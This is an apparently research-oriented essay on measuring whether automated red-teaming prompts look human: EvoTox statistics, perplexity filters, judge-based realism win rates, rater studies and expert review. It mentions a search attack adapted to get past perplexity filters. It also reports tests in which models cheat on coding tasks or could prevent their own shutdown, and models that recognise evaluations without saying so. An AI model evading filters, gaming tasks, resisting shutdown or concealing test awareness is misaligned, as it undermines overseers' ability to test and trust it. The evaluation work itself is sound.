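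### Many comparisons, one winner

At the 5% level, one in twenty comparisons between equally good methods will look significant by chance. In Z independent comparisons, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^Z, which is 64% for twenty comparisons. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons.

EvoTox's main result remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons. The study compared four versions of EvoTox with five baselines on eight pairings, and with four baselines on the three DeepSeek V3 pairings, for a total of 208 comparisons. The correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/208 ≈ 0.00024, and every p-value was below 0.0001.

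Corbo and colleagues also compared the four versions with each other, in 66 uncorrected tests. The version with a history of earlier rewrites did clearly worse in 30 of the 33 tests that included it, and the three exceptions all come from DeepSeek V3 acting as its own generator. Only one of the other 33 tests had a p-value below 0.05. In that test, on DeepSeek V3 with Vicuna as the generator, the gaslighting version beat the plain one (p = 0.0078). At least one result that extreme would occur by chance in about 23% of sets of 33 independent tests, so Corbo and colleagues are right to draw no conclusion from it. But the tests can't show that the other three versions are equally good, because with 100 sessions a true Â of 0.55 would usually go undetected.

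Reporting only the best variant causes the same problem less visibly. If four variants each have a true ASR of 50% and each gets its own 100 goals, the best will score about 55% on average. Using the same goals for all four usually reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. Corbo and colleagues avoid it by reporting all four versions. However, they chose some settings from trial runs and don't specify whether the seeds in those runs were separate from the ones in the main test. Any resulting advantage is probably small compared with the gaps they found, but it could change the ranking of methods that are only a few points apart.

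### How many runs

Corbo and colleagues took their tests from guidance for randomised algorithms, programs whose results differ from run to run. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, reviewed 16 software engineering papers from 2009 that used such programs. Many relied on a single run, only five used any statistical test, and none reported a standardised effect size. Arcuri and Briand recommend at least 1,000 runs of each method on each problem, or an explanation of why that was impossible. They also recommend reporting every p-value, significant or not, along with effect sizes and, if possible, their confidence intervals. For success-or-failure results, they recommend Fisher's exact test. That test assumes separate samples, so the sign test is better when both methods attempt the same goals.

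They also argue against the Bonferroni correction. If a researcher reported two p-values of 0.04, neither would count as significant after the correction, so the researcher might be tempted to leave one out. They also argue that someone choosing a testing tool will pick the one that did better, whether or not the difference is significant. This is reasonable advice for choosing a tool, but a paper that announces a discovery after dozens of comparisons needs some correction, or at least a full list of p-values so that readers can apply their own.

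Each EvoTox test involves a large language model and takes about 12.7 seconds, so 100 sessions take almost 18 hours for each version on each pairing, and 1,000 would take more than a week. One hundred sessions were more than enough to show that EvoTox beats its baselines, but too few to rank its three closest versions. Running 1,000 would have reduced the margin of error on Â from about 0.08 to 0.025.

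## Measuring by machine whether prompts look human

Developers of red-teaming methods often report that their prompts look human, and they have good reasons to want this. A company testing how its chatbot treats ordinary customers learns little from a failure on gibberish, because no customer will type it. A simple filter may also catch gibberish before it reaches the model. And a capable target model may recognise an odd prompt as a test and answer more carefully than usual, which would make the red-teaming method look weaker than it is. Corbo and colleagues argue that jailbreaks rarely occur in everyday conversation, so they designed EvoTox to write prompts that could.

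Not every test needs prompts that look human. Someone who wants instructions for a crime doesn't care how the prompt looks, and an attacker who runs an open model on a private machine faces no filter. Boreiko and colleagues note that human testers have missed many unnatural attacks that work very well, and such attacks ranked first in their comparison even under a fluency limit. A developer worried about determined attackers should therefore also test prompts that look nothing like human writing.

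### Fluent, realistic or indistinguishable

Fluency and realism don't always go together. In the library test, "Kindly disclose the identity of the perpetrator" is fluent, but few library users would write it. The prompt "ok but who did it, not reading 400 pgs" is less fluent but more realistic. One of EvoTox's seeds asks how number theory can help someone get past a firewall, which is easy to read but an odd thing for a real user to ask.

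A stricter standard is that nobody can tell the generated prompts from real ones. This standard applies to the whole set of prompts, which can fail even if every prompt is realistic. For example, if all the generated prompts are about twenty words long and begin with "How", a reader who has seen a few of them will spot the rest.

### How perplexity works

The usual automatic measure is perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. If p₁, …, pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

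perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n).

Suppose a model gives the four words of "Who killed the butler" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplying the inverses of these probabilities gives 2 × 4 × 8 × 4 = 256, and the fourth root of 256 is the perplexity, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. If the last word is "mongoose" instead, with a probability of 1/10,000, the perplexity is about 28.

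One rare word raises the perplexity of a long prompt much less than that of a short one. If the other 39 words of a 40-word prompt have an average perplexity of 4, adding "mongoose" raises the prompt's perplexity only to 4.9.

### Three scoring models

Corbo and colleagues measured the perplexity of prompts with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. They trained it on a large collection of English novels instead of using an existing language model, because existing models are also trained on slang, programming languages and foreign languages, which can distort scores for English. EvoTox's prompts had about the same average perplexity as the random draws from HarmfulQA and the requests in MaliciousInstruct. AdvBench, the jailbreak templates and AutoDAN all had significantly higher perplexity, with large effect sizes.

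This is good evidence that EvoTox's rewriting keeps prompts about as fluent as the questions it starts from, but weaker evidence that they look human. The jailbreak templates scored as less natural than a language model's rewrites, even though people wrote them. AdvBench also scored worse, although it consists of harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. A model trained on novels gives low probabilities to words and sentence forms that are rare in fiction, whoever wrote them. HarmfulQA, which Corbo and colleagues treat as the human reference, is a research dataset rather than a record of what people typed into a chatbot.

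Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Do No Harm*, tested chatbots as counsellors, using a language model to play a distressed client. They scored the client's messages with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and flagged anything above 100, a common cut-off. Their method's prompts averaged between 15 and 18 on eight target models, and none exceeded 100. Four rival methods averaged between 19 and 168. They take the low scores as a sign of human-like dialogue, but don't report what real clients would score. The cut-off also excludes very little, since one rival averaged between 58 and 74 and had at most 11% of its prompts flagged on any target.

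Boreiko and colleagues designed the fluency limit in their comparison to exclude gibberish and little else. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and Reddit posts. The probability that token b follows token a is then

P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs),

with 1 added to each pair's count so that a new pair doesn't get a probability of zero. They calculate the perplexity of every run of eight tokens in a prompt, which contains seven pairs, and reject the prompt if any run reaches 38,276. They chose this threshold because 99.9% of ordinary text passes it.

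| Study | Scoring model | Context for each prediction | Standard for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corbo and colleagues | 5-gram model trained on novels | Four words | Questions from HarmfulQA |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-2 | The text so far | A cut-off of 100 |
| Boreiko and colleagues | Bigram model built on a trillion tokens | One token | A cut-off of 38,276 in any run of eight tokens |

The two cut-offs are so far apart partly because a model that sees only the previous token gives the next one a low probability far more often than a model that sees the whole text. The higher limit is also very loose. Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of one in a thousand and a very rare pair one in a billion. A run with one very rare pair has a perplexity of about 7,200 and passes, while a run with two has about 52,000 and fails. One strange word or typing error therefore usually passes, but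 a string of random characters does not. Checking short runs also stops an attacker from hiding gibberish at the end of a long, ordinary text, where it would barely change the average.

### Why the lowest score is not the most human

Machine-written text is often more predictable than human text, because a language model tends to choose likely words. Corbo and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that very low perplexity can indicate poor text, though they label their own chart "the lower the better". The problem is worse for the simulated counselling clients, because a person in distress may leave sentences unfinished, repeat themselves or misspell words, all of which raise perplexity. A careless user may do the same. A score of 16 could therefore mean that the simulated client writes more smoothly than real clients do.

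The perplexity scores of generated prompts should be compared with the spread of scores for real prompts from the same kind of user. Suppose 90% of real prompts to a chatbot score between 25 and 400, with a median of 80. One method's prompts all score between 15 and 18, and another's score between 30 and 350. The first method has the lower perplexity, but all of its prompts score below nearly all real ones. The effect size Â from the EvoTox comparison can express this as the chance that a generated prompt scores higher than a real one. It would be below 0.05 for the first method and near 0.5 for a close match. The spreads still need to be compared, because a method whose prompts all scored exactly 80 would also have an Â of 0.5.

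The real prompts should be similar in length to the generated ones. A model like GPT-2 has little context at the start of a text and usually predicts later words better, so a long story may get a lower score than a short question, even if both are equally natural. The prompts should also match in register and language. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 HarmBench requests, their filter rejected 69% of the Finnish versions, 60% of the Hungarian and 52% of the Czech and Polish, but only one of the English originals. The filter would therefore often reject prompts that people write in Finnish.

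A search can also be adapted to a given perplexity limit. In a test with 50 goals on Llama 2 7B, the random-search attack PRS had an ASR of 90% with no filter. Boreiko and colleagues adapted it to their own limit, and separately to a filter based on Llama 2's own perplexity. The ASR was 62% in both cases, although getting past the Llama 2 filter took about 4.5 times as much computation. When a method has searched for prompts below a limit, their being below it is not independent evidence that they look human.

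### Asking a model which conversation is real

A newer measure compares whole conversations. A language model acting as judge reads two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and has to pick out the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it gets this wrong:

realism win rate = (pairs in which the judge takes the test for the real conversation) / (all pairs).

A rate near zero means that the judge almost always spots the test, and 50% means that it does no better than guessing.

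*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) applied the measure to Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic. Petri's generator plays the user and also invents the files and tool results that the target model sees. In 50 tests, it gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 programming tasks that the model could complete only by cheating. The judge compared the transcripts with real sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the generator could copy from real system prompts, tool descriptions and code.

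Later studies tried other ways to improve realism. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) had the generator draft four versions of each step and revise each one using criticism from a second copy of the target model. That copy then chose the version that looked most like real use. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cut off real programming sessions partway and let the generator write up to three further exchanges.

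| Study | Target model | Ordinary tests | Improved tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6% | 32.8% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Lim and Neo | Average of three models | 29% | 42% |

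The best win rate, 42%, is about as high as Lim and Neo's tests could be expected to score, since the real sessions they started from won 43% of the time against other real sessions. But the judge read the real beginning of each session along with the generated continuation, and 92% of the variation in win rates came from which session a test started from. The comparison also used only ten sessions. It shows that a few generated exchanges can continue a real conversation without spoiling it, which is easier than inventing a convincing conversation.

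Rates from different studies aren't comparable, because they depend on the judge. In the tests by Ahlqvist and colleagues, each target model judged its own transcripts. In a further experiment, ordinary tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 had a win rate of 66%, while those of the more capable Opus 4.7 had 3%, though Haiku's tests were probably not much more realistic. When Kissane and colleagues varied the judge and the target separately, the rate changed a lot with the judge but little with the target.

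Using the target as critic, selector and final judge also means that the search optimizes prompts for the same model that scores them. This matters more if the aim is to imitate human users than if it is to keep that model from noticing a test, because the generator may have learned only what the target expects users to write. Making prompts more realistic can also make them follow the assigned scenario less closely. With GPT-5.5 as the target, a score for how closely the generator followed its scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. A comparison of attack methods should therefore check that the more realistic method still pursues the same attack goals.

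Judges also tend to rate harmful conversations as unrealistic, which is a further difficulty for red teams. Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations with one another, and it rated those with harmful requests as the least realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. In a test where the target model could prevent its own shutdown, using real system prompts and tools left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the real system prompts and tools raised it only to 19.3%. Harmful prompts should therefore be compared with real harmful prompts, scored by the same judge. A low win rate against everyday questions may only reflect the judge's bias against harmful requests.

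Asking a judge for a realism score is simpler than a direct comparison but less informative. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, had three models rate the realism of Petri's programming tests from 1 to 10. Most groups of tests made without real code to copy from averaged between 7.4 and 8.7. Kissane and colleagues had found that a judge could almost always tell similar tests from real sessions, so tests with high scores may still differ from real sessions in ways that a direct comparison would reveal. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was at most 0.15 for the realism scores. Slater and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of scores rather than real disagreement, but the scores are still a poor basis for ranking methods. Individual scores can also be badly wrong. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently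 rated real Claude Code sessions as tests.

### When the target suspects a test

Researchers also count how often the target model says, in its reply or visible reasoning, that it may be in a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier tests in which some models did so 17% to 21% of the time. In Lim and Neo's 900 tests, no model asserted that it was being tested, and a scan flagged five transcripts as unsure. The same scan flagged one of 100 real sessions, so a few flags are normal even outside tests.

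A model's failure to mention being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. GPT-5.5 rarely mentioned being tested, but when Ahlqvist and colleagues asked it to compare its ordinary tests with real conversations, it mistook a test for a real conversation only 1% of the time. They treat how often a model says it suspects a test as a lower bound on how often it recognises one. How often it recognises a test when asked is closer to an upper bound, because a model may not consider the question unless someone raises it.

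Newer models can voice suspicion less often even as they get better at recognizing evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor's figures were 72% and 11%. If both of Opus 4.6's figures applied to the same conversations, it could have identified at least 79% of those in which it didn't mention being evaluated, so a tester would learn almost nothing from its silence.

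A model might suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Its written reasoning may leave out things that affect its behaviour, and some companies show only a summary of that reasoning or none at all. Training can also change what a model writes without changing what it recognises. Researchers therefore look for signs of suspicion in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes a method that translates activations into readable descriptions, which revealed unspoken awareness of testing in Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports such awareness in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

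Newer models still show this awareness. Anthropic described it in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. If written reasoning also becomes less informative, a model's not mentioning this awareness will be even weaker evidence that it is absent. The 29% for Mythos Preview comes from a suite of behavioural tests, and the rate for a single rude or harmful question could be very different.

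Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated as their tests became more realistic. In two of the pairings Slater and colleagues tested, giving the generator real code raised the realism scores and lowered the cheating scores, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8 out of 10. If the target had been behaving well only because it suspected a test, more realism should have led to more cheating. The real code probably changed the task as well as its appearance, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of realism. To do that, a tester would have to give the target the same request in two settings, one more convincing than the other, and check that both offered the same opportunity to misbehave.

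## Asking readers to rate the prompts

Perplexity and AI judges only approximate how people would judge a prompt, and their scores sometimes differ from human ratings. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026), a language model rewrote sentences to make them harder to translate. On automatic measures, the rewrites scored about as natural as the originals or slightly more so, but ten human annotators found them somewhat less natural. Researchers who call their prompts human-like should therefore have people rate them, and the results will depend heavily on what the raters are asked.

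### Three different questions

Raters in the library test could answer any of these:

- How easy is this prompt to read?
- How likely is it that a library user would type it?
- Did a person or a program write it?

The first question is about fluency, the second about realism and the third about authorship. The answers can differ widely for the same prompt. For example, people wrote the jailbreak templates, so "a person" is the right answer to the third question, but many templates are long and convoluted, and hardly any ordinary user would write one.

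For *Templated or fully synthetic?*, a study of prompts on political topics, Chalkidis (2026) had three people rank the prompts in 120 sets of three by how likely a real user would be to type them. Each set had one prompt from real chat logs, one made by filling in a template and one written by a language model, all on the same topic and with the same purpose and political slant. The raters could give ties and didn't know that the prompts came from three sources. The model's prompts had an average rank of 1.26, almost the same as the real ones (1.25), while the templated ones came last with 1.53.

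The instructions listed typical signs of a real prompt, such as typing errors and casual language. Such a list would favor a generator that adds typing errors, so it's safer to leave the list out or test whether it changes the ranking.

### Designing the study

Once the question is settled, the rest of the design follows in roughly this order:

1. Find human-written controls. The best are messages that real users sent to a similar chatbot, matched to the generated prompts by topic and length. Without them, raters can say which method reads best but not whether any of them reads like a user.

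2. Draw the prompts at random from those the paper makes its claim about. If the claim is that successful attacks look natural, draw from the successful ones. Prompts from early in a search may still be close to their seeds and make the method look better.

3. Hide which method produced each prompt, and don't tell raters which result the researchers hope for. Shuffle the questions separately for each rater, along with which prompt of a pair comes first.

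4. Choose a format. Scoring prompts one at a time gives an absolute level, but raters use scales differently. Choosing between two prompts picks up small differences but can't reveal that both are poor. Guessing "human or machine" has a known chance level, 50% if half the texts are human.

5. Recruit people who resemble those the claim is about, and check that they are doing the work themselves. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters suspected that a language model had written 17.9% of the responses to an online survey.

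6. Decide the number of prompts and raters, the main comparison and the analysis before collecting any answers. A small pilot shows how much answers vary between prompts and between people, which determines where extra effort is best spent.

Asking raters for reasons is also worthwhile. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked for a short explanation with each answer and rejected 445 participants, 18.6% of the total, for problems such as copied, vague or contradictory explanations. The researchers could not have detected most of these problems from a choice of "A" or "B" alone.

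### EvoTox's fluency study

Corbo and colleagues recruited 81 people from their own personal and professional networks. Nearly three quarters had English at C1, the second-highest level on the European scale, or above. Everyone answered the same 60 questions, each of which showed two prompts and asked which was more fluent. The researchers defined fluency as the "ease and clarity" with which a reader can read, understand and process a text. They drew the prompts at random from EvoTox, HarmfulQA, the jailbreak templates and AutoDAN, with ten questions for each of the six possible pairings of these sources.

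An answer counted as 1 if the rater found prompt A much more fluent, 0.5 if slightly more fluent, 0 if the two were equal, and −0.5 or −1 if B was slightly or much more fluent. The table gives the average over all 810 answers for each pairing. The kappa columns show agreement between raters, first with all five answer options and then with "much" and "slightly" merged.

| A | B | Average score | Kappa, five options | Kappa, three options |
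|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoTox | Jailbreak templates | +0.50 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| EvoTox | AutoDAN | +0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| EvoTox | HarmfulQA | −0.14 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| HarmfulQA | Jailbreak templates | +0.63 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| HarmfulQA | AutoDAN | +0.15 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Jailbreak templates | AutoDAN | +0.06 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

EvoTox's prompts were clearly easier to read than the templates and slightly harder to read than the HarmfulQA questions. EvoTox starts from those questions, and its rewriting seems to make them a little less clear.

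The study asked readers how easy the prompts were to read, so it can't show whether the prompts look human-written. Scoring close to HarmfulQA isn't evidence of that either, because Corbo and colleagues describe HarmfulQA's questions only as "human-validated", not as written by users.

The raters were also general readers, not domain experts who know what users of a particular service write. This would be a serious limitation if they were judging realism, but it matters little for ease of reading. Because the raters knew the researchers, some may have guessed which method was new, even though the prompts were unlabelled.

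The study could have used its 60 questions better by dropping the three of its six pairings that don't involve EvoTox. That would have left 20 questions for each of the other three.

### What Fleiss' kappa measures

Fleiss' kappa compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance. Suppose five raters answer four questions about prompts A and B:

| Question | A much more fluent | A slightly | Equal | B slightly | B much | Pairs of raters who agree |
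|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 of 10 |
| Share of all answers | 30% | 40% | 10% | 15% | 5% | 35% |

Five raters form ten pairs. On the first question, the three who answered "much" make three agreeing pairs and the two who answered "slightly" make one. Averaged over the questions, the observed agreement P is 0.35. If raters picked answers at random in the proportions of the bottom row, two of them would agree with probability

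Pₑ = 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.285.

Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieve:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.35 − 0.285) / (1 − 0.285) ≈ 0.09.

By the usual labels this is "slight" agreement, although the raters hardly disagree about which prompt is better. Kappa counts "much" and "slightly" as completely different answers. If we merge them, observed agreement rises to 0.80 and chance agreement to 0.54, and kappa becomes (0.80 − 0.54) / 0.46 ≈ 0.57. Because merging raises both observed and chance agreement, kappa doesn't always rise. For EvoTox against AutoDAN it fell from 0.15 to 0.13, so the raters disagreed about more than strength of preference in that comparison.

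Merging rating categories is reasonable if the claim is only about which prompt reads better, but researchers should decide on it in advance or report the figures with and without merging, as Corbo and colleagues do. For example, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), four raters judged each attack's success on a five-point scale, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.32. The highest kappa, 0.55, came from reducing the scale to two categories and leaving out the rater who had written the attack.

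Kappa can also be low when raters clearly prefer one method. Suppose four out of five raters prefer method A on every question. Two randomly chosen raters then agree 60% of the time, but chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so kappa is −0.25. With 81 raters and about the same split, it would be close to zero. Kappa is high only if answers vary between questions and raters agree on which questions get which answer. When one method is somewhat better on every question, the answers vary little between questions, so kappa stays low.

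The low kappas for EvoTox therefore don't invalidate its average scores. If the raters had answered at random, the score against the templates would have been near 0 instead of 0.50. But the answers only show a tendency across many people, and single ratings from such a study are too unreliable to identify the most fluent prompts.

### Why 81 raters can't replace more prompts

In the EvoTox study, raters agreed most on a comparison that showed one of the smallest differences. For HarmfulQA against AutoDAN, the three-option kappa is 0.69, but the average score is only 0.15. Most answers must have been strong preferences, with most raters choosing the same prompt on any one question but the preferred prompt changing between questions. Raters probably preferred AutoDAN's prompt on about four of the ten questions, so another ten questions might have reversed the result.

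The published significance tests do not account for this problem. Corbo and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks scores by their distance from zero, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative scores separately. With one average score for each of the 81 raters, all the ranks together would sum to 3,321. The published sums run from 6,145 to 18,008, so the researchers must have pooled individual answers and treated them as independent, although 81 answers about the same two prompts are not.

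The earlier correction for repeated attempts at one goal shows how much this matters. If s is the standard deviation of the answers and ρ the correlation between answers to the same question, it gives the average a variance of about

s² × [ρ / 10 + (1 − ρ) / 810].

The first term depends on the number of questions, and adding raters cannot reduce it. The table gives 95% margins of error, using the larger of the two kappas as a rough stand-in for ρ. The multiplier is 2.26, which is larger than usual because there are only ten questions.

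| Pairing | Average score | Margin if all answers were independent | Margin allowing for ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoTox and jailbreak templates | +0.50 | ±0.04 | ±0.25 |
| EvoTox and AutoDAN | +0.13 | ±0.05 | ±0.21 |
| EvoTox and HarmfulQA | −0.14 | ±0.04 | ±0.15 |
| HarmfulQA and AutoDAN | +0.15 | ±0.06 | ±0.53 |

EvoTox's lead over the templates is well outside the margin of error. Its small deficit against HarmfulQA is borderline, and its lead over AutoDAN could be due to chance in which prompts were drawn. The margins are approximate because they use kappa, which isn't quite the right correlation, but the lead over AutoDAN would be secure only if the true margins were much narrower.

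Using more prompts would have made the estimate more precise without requiring more answers. If the study had compared EvoTox with AutoDAN on 81 questions instead of ten, with each rater answering ten of them, it would still have collected 810 answers, but the margin of error would have shrunk from ±0.21 to about ±0.08. Adding raters while keeping only ten questions would not have reduced the margin.

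As with repeated attempts, the simplest sound analysis averages the answers to each question first, so that ten questions count as ten results. A fuller one uses a mixed-effects model, which describes each answer as

score = overall average + effect of the question + effect of the rater + remaining variation.

The model estimates how much ratings vary between prompts and between raters, and its margin of error for the overall average reflects both. It also works when different raters see different prompts. A claim about a method's prompts in general needs to account for both kinds of variation, because the prompts in the study are a sample, just as the raters are.

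### Can readers recognise machine-written text?

Researchers often test human-likeness by asking people to guess whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and they treat a score near 50% as success. Clark and colleagues showed in 2021 that such a score may mean little. They gave each of 780 crowdworkers five stories, news articles or recipes. The workers identified the source 57.9% of the time when the texts were a mix of human and GPT-2 writing, and 49.9% of the time when GPT-3 replaced GPT-2.

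Raters judged almost two thirds of GPT-3's texts to be human, but they said the same of almost two thirds of the texts people had written. A paper that reported only the first figure would make the generator sound more convincing than it was. Agreement between raters was near zero, and some took features such as spelling mistakes as signs of a human writer while others took them as signs of a machine. Of three short kinds of training, the best raised raters' accuracy at telling the texts apart to 55%.

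Newer research mostly agrees. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Only two of its 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above chance (50%). This is partly because the review used the number of raters as the sample size, regardless of how many texts they judged. For example, two people who screen applicants to a physical therapy programme were right 97% and 99% of the time, but still didn't count as clearly above chance.

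What raters know beforehand also affects their judgments. In one small study in the review, people warned that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who weren't warned. Researchers should therefore report exactly what they told their raters.

Raters' familiarity with language models seems to matter most for recognizing machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paired human-written articles with machine-written ones that had the same titles. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 56.7% of the machine-written articles but flagged about half of the human ones. Five who often used them for writing caught 92.7% and flagged about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of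 300 articles.

The group had only five people, and the researchers chose four of them because they resembled an early high scorer. One of the five later detected only 16.7% of the articles from a newer model. The result still shows that the ability to recognize machine-written text depends on the reader. It may also depend on the length of the text, because an article of several hundred words contains many more clues than a one-line prompt.

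Long surveys can also lower accuracy. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that people improved over their first 15 to 20 news items and got worse after about 30. EvoTox's raters compared 60 pairs. The 30-item figure is uncertain, though, because the counts in *Can Humans Tell?* are inconsistent. It reports 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, which is about two each, but gives a minimum of five.

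The target model may recognise a prompt as machine-written even if every human reader thinks a person wrote it. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, published on December 1, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models can recognise machine-written documents. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. The documents averaged about 750 words, so short prompts are probably harder to classify. Machine-written text also isn't proof of a test, since real users paste it into chatbots too.

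### When raters do worse than chance

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether chatbots flatter users or encourage them to become dependent, also includes a rating study of generated test prompts. Language models rewrote real users' messages to make such behaviour more likely, much as EvoTox rewrites its seeds. Another model then ranked each rewrite against three other prompts by how likely a human was to have written each one, and discarded the rewrite if it came last.

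Seven people each saw ten pairs of prompts, one real and one rewritten, and had to pick the real one. They were right 29% of the time. In a second survey, which used rewrites the filter had discarded, they were right 36% of the time. Huang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the rewrites are "indistinguishable" from real messages.

The raters in the first survey probably noticed a difference between the rewrites and the real messages but mistook the rewrites for the real ones. If they couldn't tell the two apart, they should have been right about half the time, or on about 35 of the 70 answers. They got 20 right. If the answers were independent, guessing would produce a score that low less than once in a thousand tests. Reversing the raters' answers would have made them right 71% of the time.

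If everyone saw the same ten pairs, a few misleading ones could also account for much of the result, which is again the problem of too few prompts. The results still support the claim that readers accept the rewrites as human, but not the claim that no difference exists. A target model might detect the same difference and interpret it correctly.

This study has a better control than EvoTox's, because its reference prompts are real user messages, and its question is about authorship rather than ease of reading. EvoTox's study has far more raters and lets them rate two prompts as equal, but both studies use too few prompts.

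### Looking after the raters

*PersonaTeaming* notes that one reason to automate red teaming is to protect human testers from too much harmful material. A rating study exposes people to such material again. EvoTox's fluency raters each read 120 prompts, including questions about crimes and rewrites that lean towards racist or sexist replies, and the experts who rated the replies read worse material.

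Although their texts were mostly harmless, Clark and colleagues got approval from an ethics board, warned participants that the texts might contain harmful language or themes, and let them comment on the experience afterwards. Participants earned an estimated $10 an hour. Russell and colleagues had raters sign a consent form and paid them about $15 to $30 an hour.

The warning to raters should name the kinds of content in the prompts, because "may be offensive" doesn't tell people whether they will be reading insults about their own religion or descriptions of self-harm. Raters should be able to stop at any point without losing pay, and should know whom to contact if something upsets them. Researchers who recruit friends, students or colleagues should take particular care, because these people may find it harder to refuse or drop out. If the question is only about the prompts, showing raters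 only the prompts avoids exposing them to the replies.

Raters should also be able to skip a prompt, but they will probably skip the most offensive ones. If one method produces more of those, the remaining ratings will reflect its milder output, so the report should give the number of skipped prompts for each method. Giving each person fewer prompts reduces exposure and fatigue, and a study can do this without losing precision by spreading more prompts over the same number of raters.

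## Asking domain experts whether prompts are realistic

Domain experts can judge whether a prompt resembles what a particular kind of user would write because they have worked with such users. General readers usually can't, though they can tell whether a prompt is clear and sometimes whether a person wrote it. For the library's chatbot, the expert would be a librarian who answers patrons' questions every day. For a chatbot that people turn to in distress, it would be a psychotherapist or another clinician.

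### What experts notice

In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) tested AI therapists on simulated patients with alcohol use disorder. They then interviewed nine evaluators (six professionals and three graduate students) about how realistic the patients were. The evaluators recognised patients who deflected questions, rejected help or agreed to turn up and then didn't. One objected to the phrase "functional reward", which sounds like a clinician rather than a patient. Another noticed that one patient sounded too hopeless for someone at the stage of actively changing his drinking.

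The evaluators disagreed about the patients' metaphors. Some found the language artificial. One compared it to a dramatic Disney film, but added that people can be more dramatic when they type than when they speak. A clinician explained that people with substance-induced psychosis often ramble and use metaphors drawn from what they know through work or education. An expert can judge whether a metaphor suits a particular client, while a general reader might have taken every elaborate one as a sign of machine writing. But the expert needs the researchers to say whom the prompt is meant to represent.

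### What experts can't vouch for

A clinician can say "I have had a client like this" but can't say how many chatbot users write such messages, because clinicians mostly see people who have sought treatment and many chatbot users haven't. Only usage records can show how common a message is. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites one such figure from OpenAI, which reported that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. Experts may agree that a prompt is realistic even if only one user in a million would send it, so the attack success rate on prompts they approve is not an estimate of how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use.

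Experts may also know the users but not how they write to chatbots. A therapist who talks with teenagers may never have read the messages they send to one. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on simulated conversations with 13- to 17-year-olds and had clinicians check whether the messages were realistic. They acknowledge that no adolescents checked them. Teenagers might be better judges of slang and texting habits.

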